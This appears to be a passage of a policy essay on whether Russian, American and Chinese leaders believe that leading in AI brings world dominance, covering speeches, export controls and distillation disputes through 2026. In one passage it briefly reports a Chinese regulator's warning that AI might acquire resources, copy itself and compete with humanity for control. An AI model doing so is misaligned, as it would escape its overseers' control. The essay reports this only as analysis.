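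At the AI Journey conference in November 2025, Putin said that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could influence the views of entire nations. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he considered homegrown models vital to preserving Russian sovereignty. Three months later he set up an AI commission whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) notes that the commission's tasks include analysing the "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinating measures to "neutralize" them. The finance minister and the head of Sber are also members, so security is only part of the commission's work.

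*Выхода нет* (2025) ("No Way Out"), a column published by the state news agency RIA Novosti two days after the November 2025 speech, claims that every strategic document on AI by Russia's rivals rests on Putin's 2017 statement that the leader in AI will rule the world. It treats the American AI plan of July 2025 as the start of a new cold war, in which the United States means to monopolise AI and shut out Russia and China. "Every" is surely an exaggeration, and a column is not government policy, but it illustrates how such a belief can spread. Putin says that the leader will rule, foreigners quote him when they argue for their own programs, and Russians then read those programs as a bid to rule.

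### Existence, a joke and a new name

Putin's strongest statement of the third belief, that one's own state must be first or close behind, came on 10 April 2026. He told a government meeting on AI that Russia's sovereignty depended on its ability to match the pace of global change, and that in the near future the Russian state's very existence would too, "without any exaggeration", according to the Russian news site Life.ru. The same day, TASS reported him saying that Russia could guarantee its security and defence only with its own language models. He wanted these to be globally competitive, and he wanted Russian companies to handle the full development cycle so that Russian engineers could control all the settings, according to TASS's *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*.

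A state can keep pace with others without leading them, so this is the "close behind" version of the belief. Putin also did not say who would end Russia's existence or how, and he was speaking to officials he wanted to hurry.

In August 2026 Russian media reported that Putin was not afraid of threats from AI, but the report deserves very little weight. RT's *Путин заявил, что не боится угроз от ИИ-технологий* (2026) describes a meeting in Novosibirsk where Putin asked young scientists what threats AI might pose. A student told him he had nothing to fear, and Putin answered with a smile that he had never been afraid of anything.

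Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, was more serious in October, when he objected to the American government starting to call AI "super intelligence". In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he connected the new name with an American strategy of technological dominance and complained that technology and resources were becoming concentrated in a few states and corporations. He also thought the term departed from the principle that humans should keep control of important decisions. A change of vocabulary is weak evidence of what Washington intends, but Alimov interpreted it to fit what he already believed about American aims, as Jervis would have expected.

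### The speech of 26 November 2026

At AI Journey in November 2026, where Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also took part, Putin recalled his famous remark that if any country achieved leadership in AI, it "would become the master of the world" (translation by Pravda.ru, 2026; "master" and "ruler" translate the same Russian word). He said the situation had since changed dramatically, and that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or long-term development. He thought a leading country must also get people and autonomous systems to work together harmoniously, and rebuild its management, industry, economy and social services for that purpose (Russian wording in Prime's *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства*, 2026).

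Putin's 2017 statement implies that the country with the world's best model would end up ruling the world, even if its ministries and factories hardly used it. His 2026 statement implies that a country using a model a year older everywhere may well be ahead.

Putin denied that the newest AI is enough to guarantee technological superiority, but he did not deny that a country needs it. He also did not rule out that a country with both the best AI and a thoroughly rebuilt economy would become master of the world. However, technological superiority is much easier to achieve than world rule, so AI that cannot guarantee superiority can hardly guarantee rule. Putin's belief that AI brings dominance is therefore weaker than it was in 2017, though he has not abandoned it.

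His remarks on monopoly changed more. He said that as AI spread through the economy and daily life, it would stop being an exclusive commodity and become a public good "that is pointless and impossible to monopolize", in the words of TASS. Three years earlier he had called a foreign monopoly dangerous, but if nobody can monopolise AI, Russia has no monopoly to prevent.

In the same speech, however, he warned that Russia must not end up in a situation where "someone presses a button and ...". He said Russians had already experienced this when foreign partners "simply left" and abandoned the enterprises they had worked with. Regnum's *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*, a sympathetic account, explains that the departure of foreign companies showed how vulnerable businesses are when they rely on foreign software. Putin thought it no less dangerous that foreigners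 might secretly use such software for their own purposes. He also repeated that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people without their noticing.

Even if AI were a public good with dozens of suppliers around the world, a Russian factory that had built its work around one of them would still stop if that supplier left. Putin now finds Russian dependence on foreign AI intolerable, and that dependence can exist without any rival having a monopoly. This fear is also better founded than the fear that AI will make someone ruler of the world, because foreign suppliers have left Russia.

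His remedies were almost all domestic. He proposed extending the national AI strategy to 2036 and continuing to develop Russian foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products run. According to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he also ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants for AI. He opposed trying to block foreign technology, which he considered impossible, and Regnum reports that he suggested letting Russian phone owners choose between domestic and foreign models. None of this sounds like preparation for an attack on another country's AI. But he did express concern about others' use of AI, saying that it could become a more powerful instrument of harm in the military sphere and that specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI.

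### Where Russia stands

Russia is far behind the United States and China. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* cites a December 2025 estimate that the lag in generative AI is three to five years. Sokolov is a Ukrainian analyst with reason to think poorly of Russian technology, but the estimate comes from a Russian government AI office at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university. An index by the British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in 2024. The Ministry of Digitalization of Tatarstan, a Russian region, acknowledges in *Ilya Nachvin discusses the launch of a large-scale AI development programme* (2026) that the country came "only 30th" in an index of AI maturity in 2025.

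Chips are one reason. Sokolov writes that Russia hopes to master the production of 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030, while the leading AI developers use 3-nanometre chips. The Russian company Delta Computers sells what it calls the country's most powerful AI platform. Its datasheet lists up to 20 accelerators from the American company Nvidia, of a type that is illegal to export to Russia. The company's founder has admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". The fear of the button therefore also applies to the machines on which Russia means to build its sovereign AI.

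Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's institutions for its weak position in AI. He recalls that in 2016 Loren Graham, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a forum in St Petersburg, "You want the milk without the cow." Graham meant that Russia had always been good at inventing things but lacked the secure property, political competition and independent courts that turn inventions into businesses. Kiselev goes further, arguing that states where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation. China fits that theory poorly, and the other causes he lists (the war in Ukraine, Western sanctions and the emigration of huge numbers of specialists) explain more of the difference between Russia and China.

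Russia does better with AI weapons. Its army uses drones that lock on to a target and steer themselves to it when jamming cuts off the operator. T2COM's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), a US Army assessment, also describes Russia's AI sector as lagging and finds that Russia relies heavily on Chinese technology for such weapons. These drones need only small, cheap chips, so a country can make them well and still be years behind in the most capable AI.

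### Did Putin change his mind?

Russia ranks 30th in AI, so Putin has an obvious motive for saying that being first matters less than it used to. The Bulgarian commentary *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (Pogled.info, 2026) places the truth somewhere between two explanations, that the technology has really changed and that Moscow is redefining a competition in which it cannot outspend American companies. It argues in part that the best American, Chinese and Russian systems now differ by only a few per cent on specialised tests, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of three to five years.

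The case that Putin really changed his mind is stronger. He had already spoken of the scale of AI's use alongside its creation in December 2024, so he did not invent the idea to excuse a recent failure. Paul Scharre, who has no stake in Russia's reputation, also sees AI as a competition in adoption. Putin gave economic reasons too. According to Sputnik, he said the most advanced models cost more and more, their commercial success was probably not guaranteed, and the banks lending to such projects were taking risks.

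Much of what Putin asked for, however, suggests that the race still matters to him. Fear of the button explains why he wants Russian models, but adequate models would be enough to address that fear. He wants globally competitive ones, and in the November speech he still said that Russia should be at the forefront. In May 2026 he described a contest among states and large companies for leadership in AI, as Samaa TV's *Putin sees AI as key battleground for global economic leadership* reports. His April remark about Russia's existence also seems odd for someone who has stopped worrying about who is ahead, though it is less contradictory than it looks, since a country might keep pace by adopting AI widely.

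It therefore seems more likely that he revised the sentence to play down a lost race, although he may also believe the revision, and it may be correct.

Whether Putin meant what he said in November matters because Russia is very unlikely to catch up soon, and it would be dangerous for him to believe literally that the leader in AI will dominate the world. If he meant it, he no longer believes this literally, which is reassuring. If he was saving face, he may still privately hold the belief he expressed in 2017, and Russia is closer to the dangerous case than the speech suggests.

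### What Russian strategists fear

Russian military writers have worried about American AI more concretely. Puranen and Kukkola analysed articles from Russian military and foreign policy journals between January 2014 and October 2024 and found seven recurring assumptions. One is that AI changes nuclear deterrence because it could make disarming and decapitating strikes possible. A disarming strike destroys a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them, and a decapitating strike kills its leaders and destroys their means of giving orders. Another assumption is that sovereignty depends on information technology, so falling behind in military AI threatens it. For this reason, even writers who acknowledge the risk of an AI arms race consider military AI essential.

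Much of the writing in the same journals is hopeful about AI. Some authors expect it to make weapons five to fifteen times more effective, though such a wide range suggests enthusiasm rather than measurement. Many treat AI as an asymmetric technology, one in which a fairly small investment could cancel out a stronger opponent's advantages. This view is nearly the opposite of the belief that the leader in AI will dominate, and it suits a country that cannot afford the investment needed to lead. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, found similar optimism among Russian military thinkers after the failures in Ukraine. They mostly maintained that their concepts had been right and looked to AI and drones for the solution.

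CNA's *The Shooting Party* (2025) concludes, however, that these thinkers still worry most about two long-standing American programs, Prompt Global Strike and missile defence. Prompt Global Strike is meant to hit any place on Earth within an hour with precise non-nuclear weapons. Missile defence, which now includes the planned Golden Dome system, is meant to stop the missiles that Russia would fire back. CNA's summary of their fears does not mention AI.

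The two studies are more consistent than they seem. In both, the Russians fear an American first strike that would leave them unable to retaliate, and the journal writers add AI to the things that could make such a strike succeed. They could fear this without believing in superintelligence or that anyone will rule the world, because an American system would only need to be good at finding missile launchers to pose this threat.

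It is uncertain how far such articles reflect policy. Puranen and Kukkola caution that Russia's academic debates do not entirely match how its armed forces prepare for war, and their sources stop before the large advances in AI of 2025 and 2026. But the government shares at least some of the interest. Sokolov reports that in December 2025 the Kremlin completed an arms program for 2027 to 2036 that provides for AI in many parts of the armed forces, including the strategic nuclear forces.

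## Do American and Chinese leaders hold the same beliefs?

The United States and China have the most advanced AI, and both have nuclear weapons, so their leaders' beliefs matter more for the risk of conflict than Putin's. In public, American officials come closer than Chinese leaders to the view Putin expressed in 2017. They talk about winning and being first, and one cabinet member has said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away in AI. Chinese leaders talk more about spreading AI through the economy, and complain that the United States is holding other countries back. But a speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of a leader's private beliefs, and some of what Chinese officials and companies did in 2026 looks more like racing than their president's speeches would suggest.

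### American leaders on winning

President Donald Trump has expressed the belief in dominance even more briefly than Putin did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan doesn't specify the prize, which could be anything from control of the software market to victory in the next war. When Trump announced a new AI task force in October 2026, he wrote that many people considered the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. That comparison implies much less than a decisive advantage, because Britain led the Industrial Revolution and profited enormously but never ruled France or Germany.

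Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, describes himself as one of the key people in charge of American AI policy, and he also manages economic relations with China. On 23 June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. ifeng's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese report with a scornful headline, adds that he ranked this above worries about safety or jobs. On 8 September he told a Breitbart News event, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He thought America's large defence budget would not protect the country if China pulled away. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he said the same of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system.

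If the American armed forces could not protect the country from a state that was ahead in AI, that state would have a decisive advantage. Bessent therefore expressed the belief that AI brings dominance about as strongly as Putin did in 2017, and he would clearly find a Chinese monopoly intolerable.

Bessent may not have meant his words literally. The Straits Times thought he was addressing the many Americans who object to data centres being built near their homes. Less than four months earlier, he had told reporters that China was second in AI and "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). The two statements are compatible, because he could believe that a Chinese lead is unlikely but would be catastrophic.

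Bessent's fear also depends on who is ahead. He told a House committee that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On this view, an American lead threatens nobody, so China has no good reason to fear it. Dean Acheson likewise thought China had no good reason to fear American troops near the Yalu.

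### The risk of not being first

Peter W. Singer thought states would settle for being "rapidly there second", and Putin now mostly wants Russia to keep pace. American officials, however, want to be first. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that not being first would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, whereas being first would help the government deal with those risks (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026).

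Clayton did not distinguish a country three months behind from one three years behind. The difference matters partly because two rival governments can both be satisfied if each would accept a close second place, but not if each insists on being first.

After the task force's first meeting, Clayton named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and said "We need to stay ahead of them", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. The United States should have little difficulty staying ahead of Iran in AI. Clayton probably included the other three countries besides China because he thinks they are hostile, and a hostile state can do damage with AI that is some way behind the best, especially if it can download a capable model for free. In the same interview, he warned about the misuse of open-source models. An American lead would do little to prevent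 that, since anyone could still use older models.

Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created on 4 October 2026 to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the government should oversee the technology, and it commands no troops. Much of its work concerns accidents and crime at home. It is reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures, and at its first meeting it set up committees on protecting critical infrastructure and on law enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton compared this to the early days of aviation,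 when the government promoted both flying and safety.

### A new name for AI

The "Super Intelligence" in the force's name means AI in general. Trump proposed the term in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, arguing that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one and asks the president's science adviser to propose another definition within 60 days.

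For now, the official term "super intelligence" covers even spam filters. The change seems to have had a largely domestic purpose. Hindustan Times connects it with AI's unpopularity, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Foreigners hear the term too. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States was proud to be "the world leader in superintelligence", according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He was using the rebranded name for AI and claiming a lead in the AI that exists today. A listener who knew only the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" could have concluded that the Americans had built something far beyond today's AI, or were about to, which would be alarming to believe about a rival.

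China's government does not seem to have made this mistake. Its foreign ministry said on 26 September that it "respects" the American wording (The Straits Times, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*). Trump wrote that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had seemed to like the new name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this.

The Chinese analyst Mei Yang (2026), in *从"人工智能"到"超级智能"* ("From 'Artificial Intelligence' to 'Super Intelligence'"), saw more strategy in the new name. Mei noticed that the legal definition had not changed, but took the name as a signal that Washington was turning AI from an industry into a project of national competition. Mei also thought the name separated present-day "artificial intelligence", which would be free to grow quickly, from "super intelligence", to which worries about the future would attach. In fact, the order gives both the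 same name. Like the leaders Jervis described, Mei saw more coordination in a rival than there was. The Super Intelligence Force also sounds more warlike in Chinese, because Mei's word for "force", *budui*, ordinarily means a military unit. Mei still correctly described the Force as a coordinating body, and compared it to the high-level groups that China's government sets up for important tasks.

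### Changes of tone in Washington

Trump sounded more cautious on 19 November 2026, when he spoke in Shenzhen at a summit of APEC, a forum of Asian and Pacific economies. He said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, though reports differ on which kind. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, which relies on notes from the White House press pool, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". If he opposes only globalist regulation, he could still accept strong national rules or an agreement with Beijing, but in both reports he also opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology, which leaves little room for either.

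The bad elements Trump mentioned are part of the technology, whoever owns it. A leader can worry about them and still want to be first, and Trump boasted of America's lead in the same speech. He also said that he would meet Xi and Putin later that day to discuss "more opportunities for all three", which is an unusual way to talk about rivals for world rule.

Bessent's tone had softened nine days earlier, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He described a new dialogue with China on AI that would cover model testing and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. One of its aims was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the countries. It is hard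 to know how much he had changed his mind, since he was about to travel to China with the president. His audience also wanted to hear about cooperation, whereas the Breitbart audience had wanted to hear about winning.

The administration has also repeatedly loosened its export controls, even though Bessent told the House committee that it was very important to keep advanced chips away from other countries. It now lets Nvidia ship its H200, a highly capable AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently adopted a racing posture either. Officials may think that the H200 is too far behind the best chips to matter, or that the sales are worth the risk. But a government that was sure there would be "no day after tomorrow" would probably not take that risk.

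Some members of Congress want to stop racing altogether. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, Reason magazine reported in November. The bill has not become law. Legislators who support a pause may still fear a Chinese lead, but they must think AI that nobody can control is more dangerous. Bessent gave the administration's answer: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Clayton also thought it unsound for the United States to back away while other countries carried on.

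### What Xi has said

Xi set out his views most fully in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, which the state news agency Xinhua published as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026). Like Trump, he compared AI to great inventions of the past, in his case the steam engine, electricity and the internet. But while Trump talks about who will win, Xi said that each of these inventions had changed how everyone lived and worked. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars.

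Xi was speaking as the host of an international conference, the day after 29 countries signed an agreement to set up an AI organisation headquartered in Shanghai. A government that is behind the United States in AI has good reason to tell such an audience that no country should lead alone. Putin did the same in 2017, when he offered to share Russia's AI if Russia ever had the best. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, presented Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy, in Ma (2026), *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*.

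At home, Xi treats AI as a matter of national strength. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), an Indian newspaper, he has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and he has pushed for an AI industry that does not depend on foreigners. This is a large claim about AI, but competing globally is a much more modest aim than ruling the world. China also competes globally in cars, and leading that industry would not let a country impose its will on all others.

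In Shanghai, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI was "always under human control". He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but he was clearly referring to it. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) points out that Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds.

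The policy he praised most was AI Plus, a 2025 national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. In November he also told the APEC summit that AI was an engine of growth and urged governments to use it to upgrade their industries. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports a Chinese figure that over 80% of major industries had already adopted AI. That figure probably includes both factories where a few clerks use a chatbot and factories that AI largely runs.

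A country that concentrates on adoption seems to believe, as Putin said in November, that using AI well matters more than having the newest model, but adoption can also help a country develop more advanced models. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists science and technology, including automated research and engineering, among the six areas that AI Plus covers. AI that automates research could help build better AI, which is how many people expect superintelligence to come about.

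### The security minister's article

Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, wrote about AI in harsher terms in September 2026. His ministry handles espionage abroad and counter-intelligence at home. In an article for the magazine of China's internet regulator, he called AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for the strategic contest between great powers. He wrote that China had to "seize the initiative" and also recognise the risks, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*.

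He listed six of them:

- Hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and so threaten the Communist Party's rule.
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
- Foreign spies can use it to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data to foreign AI products.
- Countries that are ahead can monopolise the technology.
- AI disrupts society faster than laws can adapt.
- It changes how armies fight.

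Chen came closest to the belief in dominance on the last of these. He wrote that whoever used algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely would hold the initiative on the battlefield, and that AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one in Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel. Putin made a very similar remark in 2025 about "huge advantages on the battlefield." Neither man said that such advantages would let a state rule others.

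His comments on monopoly resemble Putin's fear of dependence. He writes that certain countries use their lead in theory, models and computing power to restrict what others can buy, in the name of national security. He warns that China will be shut out, but does not suggest that anyone will use AI to conquer it. His remedies, like Putin's, are mostly domestic: Party leadership, better monitoring, and research on chips and software.

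Chen's fear of cyberattacks is more immediate, because the systems already exist. He said two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, mark a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale. According to an extract on the finance site JRJ, he put the number of Chinese AI users at more than 500 million by June 2026. This is a success for AI Plus, but it also gives attackers more targets.

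Chen's job as security minister is to look for threats, so his article may not represent Xi's view, just as British military planners did not represent Chamberlain's. Still, the Party had not previously said so much about AI's dangers at so high a level, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. The newspaper contrasts Chen, who seemed more worried that foreigners would control AI, with Americans who warn that it could escape human control.

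The strongest Chinese statement about monopoly comes from outside the government. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that this was why it was so committed to AI leadership. He added that China's control of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, would deny the United States any chance of using AI for evil. Gao does not set policy, but his argument shows how easily someone who finds a rival's monopoly intolerable can conclude that their own country must lead. An American who heard only that China was committed to AI leadership could miss that Gao's stated reason was to prevent any country from dominating AI.

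### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China is less secretive and imposes fewer controls on technology than the nuclear powers did in their arms race, and it does not clearly speak or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI risk, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. American technology companies do much of the lobbying, and a foreign race gives them a convenient argument against regulation, much as the US Air Force had an interest in claims of a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

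Washington has discussed a race more openly than Beijing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". Xi set no such goal in his Shanghai speech.

This case has two weaknesses. The story's usefulness to American companies is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. The evidence about China is also rather old. The paper dates from October 2026, but the works it cites on whether China is racing date from April 2026 or earlier, and a good deal happened after that.

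A Wall Street Journal report in Mint provides the best evidence that Chinese leaders share American leaders' beliefs. When Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, officials in Beijing were alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August the Chinese company Z.AI said it had matched Mythos. In July its co-founder Tang Jie had told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". Z.AI and other Chinese companies say openly that their goal is AGI. China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

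Chinese officials have also considered the possibility of superintelligence. In 2025 the internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Unfamiliarity with the idea alone therefore probably does not explain why China is not racing to build it. But some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Journal that such dangers seemed distant because their laboratories were still months or more behind the Americans.

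On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies also accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. This is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The agencies thought the companies might have acted "with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that the government ordered it. China's commerce ministry replied that many AI companies distil models and that the charge was groundless.

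Distillation is good evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up, but not that they want to get ahead, because a model trained on another model's outputs seldom outperforms it.

The two sides disagree partly because "racing" can mean several things. Chinese companies are plainly trying to reach the American level, and the government pushed them to match at least one American capability. By that definition, China is racing. It is much less clear whether the government is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate. A simpler explanation for the push to match Mythos is that the government had just learned that foreigners could find security holes in its power grid, and wanted the same tool to find them first. Tang's project is the most direct evidence of an attempt to build something beyond AGI, but it belongs to one company, which also promised to spend billions on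 understanding how AI makes decisions. If companies' ambitions are enough to show that a state is racing, then the United States has also been racing for years, regardless of what its presidents said.

Most of Beijing's public actions don't show whether it wants superintelligence. A government that cared only about growth would spread AI through its factories and develop its own chips, but so would one that secretly wanted superintelligence and was still catching up because it could not buy enough advanced chips. Beijing's use of its scarce computing power would reveal more. If officials moved chips from factories and hospitals to a laboratory working on self-improving AI, the move would be hard to explain as an effort to spread AI through the economy.

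The evidence so far suggests that China is racing to catch up. Rendall and colleagues are probably right that it is not yet racing for superintelligence, though this is less certain than it was in April. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. China's reaction to Mythos suggests that Beijing responds to what American companies release at least as much as to what Americans say.

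### How each government reads the other

American officials describe chip export controls as a way to protect a lead that keeps the country safe, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold China back. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI and continued restrictions on chips for China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of "containment provisions", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Containment was the American policy of stopping the spread of Soviet power, so the word implies hostility to China as a whole, not just concern about one technology. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

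If containment means keeping China behind in AI, the Chinese have understood American policy correctly. Bessent says explicitly that he wants the United States to stay ahead and China to go without the best chips. But the Chinese may misread the motive. An American official who fears Chinese AI and one who wants to dominate China would both restrict chips, so Beijing can't tell from the restrictions which motive is behind them.

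Americans have the same trouble interpreting China's efforts to catch up. A company that distils an American model may want customers, and a government that builds its own chip industry may want supplies that Washington cannot cut off. But a state planning to dominate would also need good models and its own chips. Bessent calls distillation "a polite scientific word for steal", and American officials also worry about Chinese models that anyone can download, which are nearly as good as American ones and far cheaper. In September, Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said that only China was happy about it, although the dispute was between Americans over electricity bills and jobs.

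The controls themselves make China's efforts to catch up look more threatening. They give Beijing a reason to make its own chips, and Americans can then cite its progress as a reason for tighter controls. On 22 June 2026 China put ten American organisations, including two large rare earth companies, on its own export control list. It also barred 46 American companies from government purchases in response to the Pentagon's decision to label Chinese technology firms as military. The next day Bessent, without naming China, warned that any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" would bring retaliation.

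This resembles the spiral model, but the harsher measures may only reveal a conflict that was already there, as they did between Japan and the United States before Pearl Harbor. If American leaders insist on being first and Chinese leaders refuse to stay second, they have a real disagreement, and better understanding would only make it clearer. If Chinese leaders mainly want safety from a cut-off and American leaders mainly want safety from attack, their aims are compatible and the spiral is causing the conflict. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, favours something like the second interpretation. She told NPR that each side wants to stop the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it.

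Even an offer to talk can reinforce the other side's suspicions. Bessent said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and concluded that the United States had to keep its lead. This reasoning follows the deterrence model, in which strength makes a rival more reasonable. But a Chinese government that was sincerely worried about losing control of AI would also want to talk, and anyone reasoning as Bessent did would still credit the American lead. China's foreign ministry, meanwhile, treated Amodei's warnings as a tactic. Since he proposed slowing down and restricting China's chips in the same essay, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the slowdown would leave them permanently behind.

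Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thought Chen's article drew red lines before the talks on AI in September. He believed Beijing treated AI safety as a contest with an adversary and would not compromise its control of data or its political security for an international agreement. Lee saw an obstacle on the American side. If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while denying it the chips to build any, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

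## Do leaders elsewhere hold them, and how can anyone tell?

A claim about "most leaders" is mainly about leaders outside Russia, the United States and China, which are only three of nearly two hundred countries. Many of the other leaders who have spoken about AI are afraid of depending on foreigners for it, and in Europe that often means depending on the United States, an ally. Hardly any of them talk as though whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

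### Early claims of wide agreement

The Vox interviewer only suspected that most leaders agreed with Putin, but Gregory Allen, an American analyst, had already been more confident. In CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), four days after the lesson in Yaroslavl, he wrote that national security leaders in the United States, China and around the world increasingly shared Putin's views. He cited as support his own report for Harvard's Belfer Center, which forecast that AI would change military technology as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had. He then wrote that, "in other words", Musk was right that each country was pursuing AI superiority. But a forecast about technology cannot show what governments want. If the forecast was right, governments had a reason to pursue superiority, but they may not have recognised it.

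In April 2019, Paul Scharre went further in CNAS's *Killer Apps*, calling Putin's view "commonplace in global capitals". He cited national AI initiatives announced by more than a dozen governments, China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and two new American strategies. This is better evidence than Allen's because it is at least about governments. But a national initiative shows only that a government thinks AI deserves a plan, and governments also have plans for hydrogen and tourism. A dozen or so is also less than a tenth of the world's governments.

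Scharre had no wish to promote the belief, because he thought talk of an arms race was mistaken and would push countries into deploying unsafe AI. But since he was writing to correct an error, he had a slight incentive to make it look common.

The claim has also spread by repetition. TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* reports a "growing belief" among officers, officials and politicians that AI could determine the balance of power, but illustrates it with Putin's sentence, which was already well known and comes from only one politician.

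### Fear of the off switch

The French have been the most outspoken about dependence, and in June 2026 the United States gave them good reason to be. On 12 June Anthropic suspended non-American users' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without warning, because the American government had ordered it to on national security grounds. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had been talking about for months. It cites smaller cases, such as Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. It also warns that data centres on French soil would not solve the problem, because an American company could still switch off the services running in them.

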